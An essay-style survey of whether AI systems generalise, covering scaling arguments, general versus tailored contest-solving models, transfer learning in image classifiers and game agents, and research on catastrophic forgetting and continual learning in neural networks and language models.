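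Gwern notes that training GPT-3 took only about twice the estimated computation of training AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero played Go, while GPT-3 could translate, write poetry and do simple arithmetic. Computing power alone can't explain that difference, so the variety of the training data must have mattered a great deal.

Gwern also explains why a large network might do more than memorise. If a model has to predict the answers to sums in its training text, the easiest solution at first is to store them, as in Chollet's imaginary lookup table. But the table grows with every new sum, while a procedure for addition stays the same size. With enough examples, the procedure becomes the simpler way to predict the text, and training should come to favour it. If so, Marcus's small networks may have failed to learn to copy odd numbers because nothing in their training favoured the general rule. Gwern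 presents this as a suggestion and says that researchers debate such questions heavily.

However, a falling loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving those answers a 1% probability to giving them 100%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, too little to notice on a loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement could hide such qualitative changes. Gwern asked how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge and when, and had no answer.

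Because of this gap, a sceptic could accept every scaling law and still reject the hypothesis. The LessWrong forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* did so. It predicted that bigger models would be useful but no "smart"er in kind than GPT-3 or even GPT-2, and that abstract reasoning would remain a relative weakness. Later models reason far better than that forecast suggests, but developers achieved this by using reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems at length before answering, as well as by making them larger.

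### General models and tailored systems

Programming contests provide an unusually direct test of Sutton's claim, because OpenAI built both a tailored system and a more general successor. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1, a general reasoning model, had a rating of 1,673 on the contest site Codeforces. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI gave o1 further training on programming and called the result o1-ioi. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. A procedure that engineers had designed then ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit. The extra training and the procedure together raised the Codeforces rating to 2,214.

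OpenAI's next model, o3, had no hand-designed contest strategy and reached a Codeforces rating of 2,724. On the six IOI problems, o1-ioi had scored 213 points out of 600 in the live competition. With the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The researchers sampled about 1,000 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 for which o3 had used the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow but simple program for the same problem and comparing the two programs' answers.

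The comparison was unequal because o3 had much more training and some newer data. But Sutton's claim is about what happens as computation grows, and the results followed the sequence he described. Tailoring gave o1 a large advantage, but o3, a more heavily trained general model, soon surpassed the tailored version.

Developers still use tailoring to get more from the models they have. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their procedure for grouping and ranking candidate programs resembles the one OpenAI built for o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports a gold-level result on the same contest from a model trained specifically for competitions.

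Olympiad mathematics followed the same pattern. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's general model Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold. Both read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limit. However, the Gemini version had some tailored help, including a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

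### Whether language models follow the lesson

Many people took the success of language models as confirmation of *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton disagreed. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that these models use massive computation but argued that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of text. In his view, they learn what a person would say, whereas an agent in the world learns what happens when it acts. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. *The Bitter Lesson* had already called for agents that can make discoveries, rather than ones "which contain what we have discovered".

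Patel replied that imitation and experience work together, since a model that has learned from text can then improve by reinforcement learning. He pointed out that AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero was better. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has given them a great deal before birth, and that training on text is a crude substitute for evolution.

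Evidence from the Go programs supports both sides. AlphaGo beat the best players by learning first from human games and then from self-play, and AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, became stronger still. But AlphaGo Zero could generate its own experience in a perfect simulator, where every game had a definite winner. Programming and mathematics offer something similar, since a computer can test a program or check a formal proof. For most other tasks, text written by people may be the only large store of experience.

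### Where the two views part

The sceptics and the believers in scale agreed that AlphaGo could only play Go. They disagreed about what would follow, and several of their disagreements are open to testing:

- whether training on one task helps with others, or skill stays where training put it;
- whether one network can keep adding skills without losing the old ones;
- whether a system can take up a new task from an instruction or a few examples, or needs a large training set every time;
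- whether a single network can act in many games and virtual worlds, when DQN and MuZero needed new weights for each game;
- whether generality comes from the design of the learner or from what it has absorbed, which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already debating in 2008;
- whether the same methods work for robots, which have no perfect simulator to practise in;
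- whether general models will overtake specialised systems at most tasks, or only where a computer can check the answers.

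## Did skills learned on one task carry over to another?

Researchers in the 2010s had two main ways of testing whether skills carried over from one task to another. Some altered a game slightly and measured how well an agent trained on the original played the new version. Others took a network trained on ImageNet and tried to use it on different kinds of pictures. The game results mostly suggested that skills did not carry over, but the picture results showed as early as 2013 that they could.

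### Breakout with a raised paddle

The Breakout tests that Marcus cited came from Vicarious, an AI company in California. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on standard Breakout and then had it play altered versions without further training. One version raised the paddle by a few pixels, and another added a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around. Movement and scoring still worked the same way.

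With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game, while the company's own Schema Network averaged 41.4. The Schema Network learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and planned backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Those rules still held with the paddle raised. A3C had learned which action to take for a given pattern of pixels, and the new layout produced unfamiliar patterns.

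The comparison has weaknesses. The Schema Network received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. When the researchers gave A3C similar information, its average rose to 11.1, still far behind. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each game, and did not report its score on the standard version. The change to the paddle may therefore not explain all of its poor play.

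However, later work supports the general finding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on Atari games that had been recoloured or made simpler to play, so that added difficulty could not explain a drop in score. Agents trained with several algorithms failed on these easier versions, although such agents had reached superhuman scores on all the standard Atari games.

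### Memorised levels

Researchers usually tested Atari agents on the same game and levels they had trained on, which had made this weakness easy to miss. Image classifiers, by contrast, were always tested on new photographs. In 2018, several groups began giving game agents separate training and test levels.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) used small mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, with a maximum score of 2.1. After training on 10 mazes, agents scored 2.1 on those mazes and about −0.1 on new ones. After training on 10,000, they scored 2.1 on both. The researchers then assigned the good and bad objects at random in each training maze, so there was no rule to learn. Agents still got the maximum score on 10 or 100 such mazes, which they could do only by memorising them.

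Atari researchers often added randomness to their tests to catch memorisation, for example by starting the agent in an unusual place or sometimes repeating its last action. Zhang and colleagues found that neither method reliably detected memorisation, because agents that had memorised their mazes still scored well on them with the randomness added.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents that trained on a single level of a Zelda game memorised it and came close to the maximum score there, but they often did worse than random play on other levels.

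Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs in training. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates as many levels as needed. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and only the number of different levels varied. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a network with DQN's design and by a deeper one.

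| Training levels | DQN's design, training levels | DQN's design, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The gap almost disappeared without any change to the learning algorithm. This fits Gwern's suggestion that varied training favours general procedures over stored answers. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2018) similarly found that agents in continuous movement tasks generalised well when the simulator was varied enough, though they memorised more when their input came from natural images.

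But thousands of levels is a lot of practice for such a simple game. The new levels also came from the same generator as the old ones, so success on them showed that an agent had learned CoinRun as a whole, but didn't test whether it would learn another platform game any faster, which is the kind of transfer Marcus had asked for.

### ImageNet features in other tasks

In vision, researchers found transfer between quite different tasks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) took a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet labels and froze its weights. They described each picture using a list of numbers, f, from a late layer instead of the network's final answers. For a new task, they trained only a simple classifier that gives each new label k the score wₖ·f + bₖ, where wₖ and bₖ are learned.

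Frozen features from a network trained on ImageNet beat systems that specialists had designed for particular tasks. On a test of bird species, the features gave 58.8% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. Combining them with a program that located the parts of each bird raised accuracy to 65.0%. Although the network had been trained to name objects rather than scenes, its features also reached 40.9% on a test with 397 kinds of scene, such as abbeys and diners, where the previous best was 38.0%.

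Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tried the same approach on tasks progressively less like ImageNet. It scored 69.0% at recognising 67 kinds of indoor scene, against 64.0% for a rival system that took weeks to select and train its detectors. It scored 86.8% on 102 kinds of flower, against 80.7% for a system that first separated each flower from its background. Both results depended on adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures. Without them, the scores were 58.4% and 74.7%, below the best rivals. Even so, one network trained for another purpose had come close to several specialised systems with little extra work.

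In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on other image datasets. They compared 16 networks on 12 datasets, including food, pets and textures. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). When they trained the same designs from random weights on each new dataset, the correlation was only 0.55.

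The 0.99 correlation holds for networks trained on ImageNet with the same settings. Kornblith and colleagues found no significant correlation for frozen features among publicly available networks, whose training settings differed. Some common training techniques had raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the features much less useful for other tasks.

### Why early layers transferred and new labels were still needed

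Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured transfer layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the categories.

Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy. Units in the first layer detect edges at various angles and patches of colour. Similar units appear in nearly every network trained on natural images, and they are useful for almost any visual task. Later layers combine these simple features into patterns that help to separate the training labels, so they depend more on the original task. Copying seven layers reduced accuracy by 8% when the two halves of the dataset were similar, and by 25% when one half contained man-made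 things and the other natural ones.

Some of the loss came from separating neighbouring layers that had adjusted to each other during the original training. Accuracy also fell when the researchers froze a network's own middle layers and retrained the layers above on the same categories, because the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. Letting the copied layers continue to learn solved this problem. The resulting networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than ones trained only on the second half, even though that half already had about 645,000 pictures.

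The last layer could not transfer this way because its units stood for ImageNet's own labels. Engineers had to replace it and fit the new weights to labelled examples. Good features reduced the number of examples needed. On a set of 101 object categories, Donahue and colleagues reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 labelled pictures per category, but only 33.0% with one. Labelled examples from the setting where the classifier would be used also improved accuracy. A classifier trained on Amazon's product photographs recognised 52% of similar objects seen through a webcam, and adding a few labelled webcam pictures raised this to 81%.

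The original labels also limited which features a network learned. For Kornblith and colleagues' best network, pretraining on ImageNet raised car-recognition accuracy only slightly, from 92.7% to 93.3%. ImageNet has more than 12,000 pictures of cars but sorts them into just 10 broad types, so training on it did not reward the network for telling one car model from another. The new task had 196 combinations of make, model and year. Pretraining still saved time, since fine-tuning across the study's 12 datasets needed about a seventeenth as many steps as training from scratch.

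### One network for several tasks

In these vision experiments, each new task still got its own output layer, and often its own fine-tuned copy of the network. Other researchers tried to train one set of weights on several tasks together. They usually mixed the tasks throughout training, which avoided forgetting old tasks while learning new ones.

Training one network on several tasks at once could hurt its performance, an effect called negative transfer. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), a DQN trained on three Atari games together reached 83.5% of the performance of three separate DQNs. A DQN trained on ten games did no better than chance on most of them.

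The paper's solution was to train a separate "teacher" network for each game and then train one "student" network to copy them all. *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft* (2016) describes how the student learns to predict each teacher's outputs, with one output layer per teacher and the other layers shared. On the three games, students no larger than a single teacher reached 105% to 117% of the teachers' performance, depending on how the researchers measured the student's error. Much of the gain came from Q*bert, because the teachers were already almost perfect at the other two games.

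*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) similarly used expert teachers, then trained the resulting network on games it had not seen. The network learned these games faster, a case of transfer between Atari games. Both methods, however, needed an expert for each original game before the shared network could start learning.

Outside games, joint training worked better. In *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017), Kaiser and colleagues at Google trained one network on image labelling, captioning, speech recognition, translation and grammatical parsing. Joint training improved performance on tasks with little data and reduced it only slightly, if at all, on tasks with plenty.

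McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, removed the separate output layers. They turned ten language tasks, including translation, summarisation and dialogue, into questions about a text. For a film review, the question might be "Is this review negative or positive?" (an example from *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, 2022). Since every answer is text, a new task needs a new question but no new output units. The shared network did better when researchers trained it further on some new tasks, and it could classify some texts without any examples of the new task.

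### Games with large scores

Atari games were harder to combine partly because their scoring systems differ so much. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a network that outputs a policy and an estimate v of the points to come. Each weight update is proportional to G − v, where G is the total that actually follows, with later points discounted.

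Suppose the network predicts 2,000 points in the game Crazy Climber and gets 2,500, while in Bowling it predicts 12 and gets 15. The errors are 500 and 3, so Crazy Climber changes the shared weights about 167 times as strongly, even though both predictions were off by 20% of the actual score. Training then favors the high-scoring game, and performance on the other suffers.

DQN had dealt with this by *clipping* rewards, so that any gain counted as at most 1 point. But an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score often instead of scoring highly. Clipping also leaves a large difference between games that give points constantly and games that rarely give any. Fixed scaling factors would not work well either, because an agent's scores rise as it learns, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

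For each game, PopArt keeps a running average μ and a typical spread σ of the totals. The network predicts a rescaled value n, and the update uses (G − μ)/σ − n in place of G − v. With a spread of 1,000 in Crazy Climber and 6 in Bowling, both errors in the example become 0.5. The actual estimate is v = σn + μ.

Whenever μ and σ change to new values μ′ and σ′, this formula would suddenly give different estimates for every screen. PopArt prevents that by adjusting the weights w and the constant b of the value output at the same moment:

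w′ = σw/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

The estimates stay the same, and only the scale on which the network learns changes.

Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games and scored each game on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Rescaling with PopArt raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7%. Without reward clipping, it raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0%. A network with separate value outputs for each game but no rescaling did slightly worse than the original, so the rescaling was responsible for the gain. During play, the network had to identify the game from the screen alone.

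The final network had trained on as many frames as 57 separate DQNs combined, and it performed better than they did. That count covers only one of the 24 copies the researchers trained in parallel to find good settings, so the whole experiment used far more frames. The researchers also tested the network only on games it had practised. The result showed that one set of weights could hold many skills without the games interfering with each other, but it left open whether practice at one game had helped with another.

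### How much of the premise was true

Skills mostly did not carry over for the game agents of the 2010s. An agent could master one level and fail on the next, and even after training on thousands of levels, it could play only that one game. Actor-Mimic was a partial exception, since training on earlier games helped the network learn new ones faster, though it did not play them well from the start. But CoinRun's results suggest that much of the failure came from too little variety in training, which more data could fix. PopArt also removed one of the obstacles to training on many games together.

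Image classifiers could already carry skills from one task to another more than two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Training on ImageNet improved their performance at recognizing birds, flowers and indoor scenes, and networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other image tasks. But a classifier could not take up a new task by itself. Someone still had to choose the labels, collect examples and train a new output layer.

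## Can one network keep adding skills without losing old ones?

Researchers trained the most successful multitask networks of the 2010s on all their tasks together. People usually learn one thing after another, and can still ride a bicycle after years without riding. When a neural network is trained on one task and then only on another, it often loses the old skill almost at once. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*, and the ability to keep adding skills while retaining the old ones *continual learning*.

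### Sums with one, then sums with two

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums containing a one, such as 1 + 3 and 8 + 1, until it made no mistakes. They then trained it only on sums containing a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

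People also forget old material when they learn something that conflicts with it, but more slowly than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

The network forgot so fast because both sets of sums used the same weights. The network coded each digit by switching on three neighbouring input units, so 1 and 2 shared two units (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989, *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*). The sum 1 + 3 switched on seven units, including one for the plus sign, and 2 + 3 switched on six of those seven.

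A simplified output unit just adds up its weighted inputs. If its total for 2 + 3 is too low by e, training raises each active weight by α·e. This raises the total for 2 + 3 by 7αe, but it also raises the total for 1 + 3 by 6αe, although that total was already correct. If sums with 1 are still among the training examples, the next 1 + 3 lowers the weights again, and training gradually finds values that suit both sums. If those examples have been removed, training no longer corrects the error in 1 + 3.

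Giving each sum its own weights would prevent this forgetting, but it would remove a neural network's main advantage, which is that it can handle new inputs because they share weights with familiar ones. French notes that researchers reduced forgetting by letting each input activate only a few units, but that these networks generalised less well.

### How forgetting became an argument against neural networks

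McCloskey and Cohen suspected a fundamental limit. A network that has to learn all its material at once can't accumulate skills over a lifetime as people do, however well it performs any one of them. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that many researchers thought catastrophic forgetting was inevitable in such networks, and they called the lack of a remedy a key barrier to general AI.

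Journalists sometimes confused this problem with the simpler one of getting a network to do several tasks at all. MIT Technology Review pointed out that DeepMind's Agent57 could learn any of 57 Atari games but had to retrain for each, and called training an AI to excel at more than one task one of deep learning's biggest open challenges. The PopArt network had already done this, but it had practised all its games together, so it did not solve the problem McCloskey and Cohen had described, in which a network forgets old tasks as it learns new ones.

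Hetherington and Seidenberg had objected to the argument from the start. They repeated the experiment and saw the same collapse in accuracy, but when they retrained the network on the sums with one, its accuracy on them rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three rounds of practice and to 97.5% in five. The network relearned these sums faster than it learned a new set of sums with three, so some of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights.

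They also questioned the training schedule, which, unlike any school, dropped sums with one completely before moving on to sums with two. When they phased the old sums out slowly while phasing new ones in, the network still got 91% of the sums with one right after 2,730 trials on other problems.

Such forgetting may not be unique to machines. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They were no quicker to learn the 40-second wait the second time, which suggests that the 8-second training had erased what they learned first. Rats that had learned both waits together could switch between them rapidly.

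### Protecting the important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which lets a network change freely except where a change would damage an old skill. After training on task A, the program records each weight's value, wᵢ*, and estimates how much task A depends on it. It then trains on task B by reducing

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here L_B is the error on the new task and λ sets how strongly to protect the old one. Fᵢ, the *Fisher information*, is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's outputs as wᵢ changes. Near the end of training, it approximates how sharply task A's error curves upwards when that weight moves. In effect, a spring pulls each weight towards its old value, and the springs are stiffest for the weights that matter most to task A.

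The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Given data from both tasks, the log-probability of a set of weights is its log-probability given A's data, plus the log-probability of B's data under those weights, minus a constant. EWC approximates the first of these terms with a bell curve centred on the old weights, so it no longer needs A's data.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after training on task A, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. Task A's error is ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)²]. Task B's error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)², which is zero when the weights add up to 4. The table compares three ways of training on B.

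| Training on task B | w₁ | w₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No protection | 2 | 2 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal springs (stiffness 5) | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| EWC (λ = 1) | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training on task B changes both weights equally and ruins performance on task A. Penalizing changes to both weights equally protects task A but prevents the network from learning task B properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) leaves the first weight almost unchanged and makes nearly all the change in the second.

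Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks to read handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. They also trained one DQN on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. They counted human-level play or better as 1 point per game, for a maximum of 10. With ordinary training the total never reached 1, because the agent forgot each game while learning the next. With EWC it learned to play several games, though it did not match ten separate DQNs.

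The experiment was much more limited than the claim in AI Business' *Google's DeepMind now has a memory* that the system could play "as many video games as it pleases". The network had about four times as many weights as a standard DQN, a few of them reserved for each game, and it kept a separate store of recent play for each game. EWC's estimates of each weight's importance were also too confident. When the researchers disturbed weights that EWC rated as irrelevant to Breakout, the agent's score still fell.

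### Adding new networks and replaying old data

Another DeepMind team avoided overwriting altogether. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, froze the network after each task and added a new one, called a column, for the next. A layer in column k computes

max(0, W·own + Σ Uⱼ·otherⱼ),

where "own" is the output of the layer below in the same column and "otherⱼ" is the output of the matching layer in earlier column j. Training adjusts only W and the U's. The new column can therefore use what earlier columns detect, but it can't change them.

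The researchers trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then added another for each of 12 other Atari games. Compared with training from scratch, the earlier columns helped on eight games and hurt on two, while ordinary fine-tuning helped on only five. This was better evidence of transfer between games than existed for most agents of the time, and the network lost none of its earlier skills.

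A drawback is that the network grows with each added column. In the basic design, ten equal columns need ten sets of internal weights and 45 sets of connections between columns, although Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used less and less of their new capacity. The program also has to be told which task it is doing so that it can use the right column.

*Replay* mixes stored examples of old tasks into new training, much as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with their sums. In 2019 David Rolnick and colleagues at DeepMind showed that replay greatly reduced forgetting in game-playing agents, and that the agents did not need to know which task they were on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had thought replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of examples grows with each one.

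### How foundation models avoid the problem

Developers of foundation models mostly avoided the problem of forgetting. They train a model on translation, arithmetic, programming and other skills in one enormous run, with the examples shuffled so that no skill is absent from the data long enough for the others to overwrite it. Users can later give the model a new task by putting instructions and examples in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the new task can't overwrite existing skills.

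The drawback is that the model retains nothing from the prompt either. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, gives three reasons why one big training run is not enough: the world keeps changing, privacy rules keep some data out of any training set, and repeating the run is extremely expensive. Developers also fine-tune their models after pretraining, for instance to follow instructions or to work in a specialised field, and this is the same kind of sequential training that made the 1989 network forget what it had learned.

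In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) gives an example of severe forgetting. A language model with 8 billion weights was trained first on ordinary prose and then on Python code. When given the opening words of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence, it continued in Python.

### Whether size and pretraining cure forgetting

Early evidence suggested that broadly trained networks forget less. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic forgetting disappeared after a network was pretrained on random samples from the same field. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned, so they required only small changes to its weights.

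Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found the same thing in much larger networks. Pretrained image and language models forgot far less than models trained from random weights, and the advantage grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models Are Continual Learners*, taught a pretrained model eight new language tasks in sequence. Replaying only 1% of the old data kept its earlier skills almost intact.

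But Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite trend in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. The researchers suggested that this might be because the larger models started with higher scores and had more to lose.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a network can add skills without losing old ones if it has spare capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights holds at most 3 megabytes. The researchers trained two models of that size, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then taught both more Spanish. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing any English, while the other, which was nearly full, lost some English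 with each gain in Spanish.

Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes with equal pretraining loss and found that the larger ones forgot less. Size therefore helps if it leaves spare capacity, but developers often use that capacity up. To reduce running costs, they build small models and train them on far more than the 20 tokens per weight that Hoffmann's team recommended, in some cases 60,000.

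How much a network forgets also depends on the method of fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers written in advance. When both methods reached the same skill on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old ability. It reinforces answers the model already sometimes produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour, while training on written answers can move the model far from it.

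### Replay without stored data

Language models can also write their own replay data, which the 1989 network could not do. In an experiment similar to the one with sums, Marek and colleagues trained a small language model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition with remainders, in that order. With ordinary training, the model lost each skill in turn. The researchers then had the model generate examples of its earlier tasks before each new one and mixed them into the training, and the forgetting disappeared.

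They tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a published model with about a billion weights, while teaching it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract or a retelling of Cinderella. During fine-tuning, the researchers penalised any change in its predictions on those passages, measured at each token by

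Σ p_old · log(p_old / p_new),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The model learned Verilog and kept nearly all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Unlike EWC, which restrains the weights, this penalty restrains the outputs, so the weights can change in any way that keeps the outputs the same. It also removes Kirkpatrick's objection about storage, since the model itself serves as the store. However, a model near its capacity still forgets, and the tests used models of about a billion weights or fewer.

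### Lost knowledge and lost access

Hetherington and Seidenberg's network relearned its sums so quickly because it had not really lost them. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a more striking case. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose home towns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came from B's list. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered even though the fine-tuning data contained none of them, and then slowly declined.

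The collapse and the decline had different causes. The model represents all questions about home towns in similar ways, so training it towards the new answers also shifts its representations of the old facts in the same direction. The model then rescales every representation to a fixed length. If the part specific to one fact has length 1 and a shared shift of length 10 is added at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the specific part to about a tenth of the total. The model still stores the old fact but gives one of the new answers instead.

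Once the model knows the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small, permanent changes to each old fact accumulate.

Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. The model recovered by itself when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts had a pattern, such as car models that come from carmakers, the shift remained useful and the model still couldn't recall the old facts. The researchers could bring most of them back by removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, which showed that much of the knowledge that seemed erased was still in the model.

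Other forgetting is harder to undo. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced a large part of it to the output weights of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. When a model trains on Korean, for example, every step slightly lowers the score of English tokens that did not come next. These pushes are tiny but always in the same direction, and the standard training rule, Adam, magnifies them. Adam changes a weight by

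α · m / (√v + ε),

where m is the recent average of the weight's gradient (the slope of the error), √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a very small constant. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 91% of a full step. With ε at 10⁻⁴, it moves by 0.1%.

Raising ε for the output weights alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, and did not slow the new learning. It did not help in the eighth, where the model had collapsed completely. Repairing the same weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. This does not contradict Palit's result, because the two groups edited different parts of the model and taught it different things. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, which use familiar words, most of the forgetting occurred outside the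 output weights.

These findings weaken the old claim that shared weights make catastrophic forgetting unavoidable. Some forgetting comes from the order of the data, some from a network that has run out of capacity, and some from the training rule, while some is only a temporary loss of access. No remedy yet covers every case. Ganguli comes closest on one measure, reporting that an added component kept an 8-billion-weight model's predictions on earlier kinds of text within about 1% of their previous quality while the model trained on prose, Python and mathematics in turn. A version that started from random weights lost about 10%, compared with 37% under ordinary training. But Ganguli has not disclosed how the component works, so other researchers can't build on it.

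### Does a useful worker need continual learning?

By 2025 the argument had moved from the theoretical limits of neural networks to the practical limits of language models at work. In the essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are valuable employees largely because they improve with practice, while a language model starts every session from the same point. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who still couldn't learn to play from them.

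Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in an interview with Patel that October. He named the lack of continual learning as one reason AI agents would take about a decade to work like employees. People seem to transfer some of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, but language models have no equivalent.

Others think existing tools can do most of this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in a later interview that continual learning might not be a barrier, given how much models learn in training and from a long prompt. A model can read a company's documents at the start of a task, keep notes for later sessions, and learn the rest in the next round of training. On this view, the weights don't need to change every day as long as the prompt contains the right information.

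Ganguli accepts part of this. By 2026 some models could take in 2 to 10 million tokens at once, enough for a great deal of project-specific knowledge. But large companies have archives too large to fit, and the model has to process the material again each time or store the results of processing it. An assistant that handled 100,000 tokens of messages and documents a day would fill even the largest of these windows in 100 working days, and then someone or something would have to decide what to leave out.

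Leading developers still rely on these substitutes. Ganguli writes that every leading language model in use in 2026 keeps the weights from its last training run, and that developers update their models by training them further on around a trillion tokens at a time. The models therefore gain skills over time from large batches of data that engineers prepare, rather than from each user's corrections. Chen and colleagues still list integrating new knowledge smoothly as an unsolved problem.

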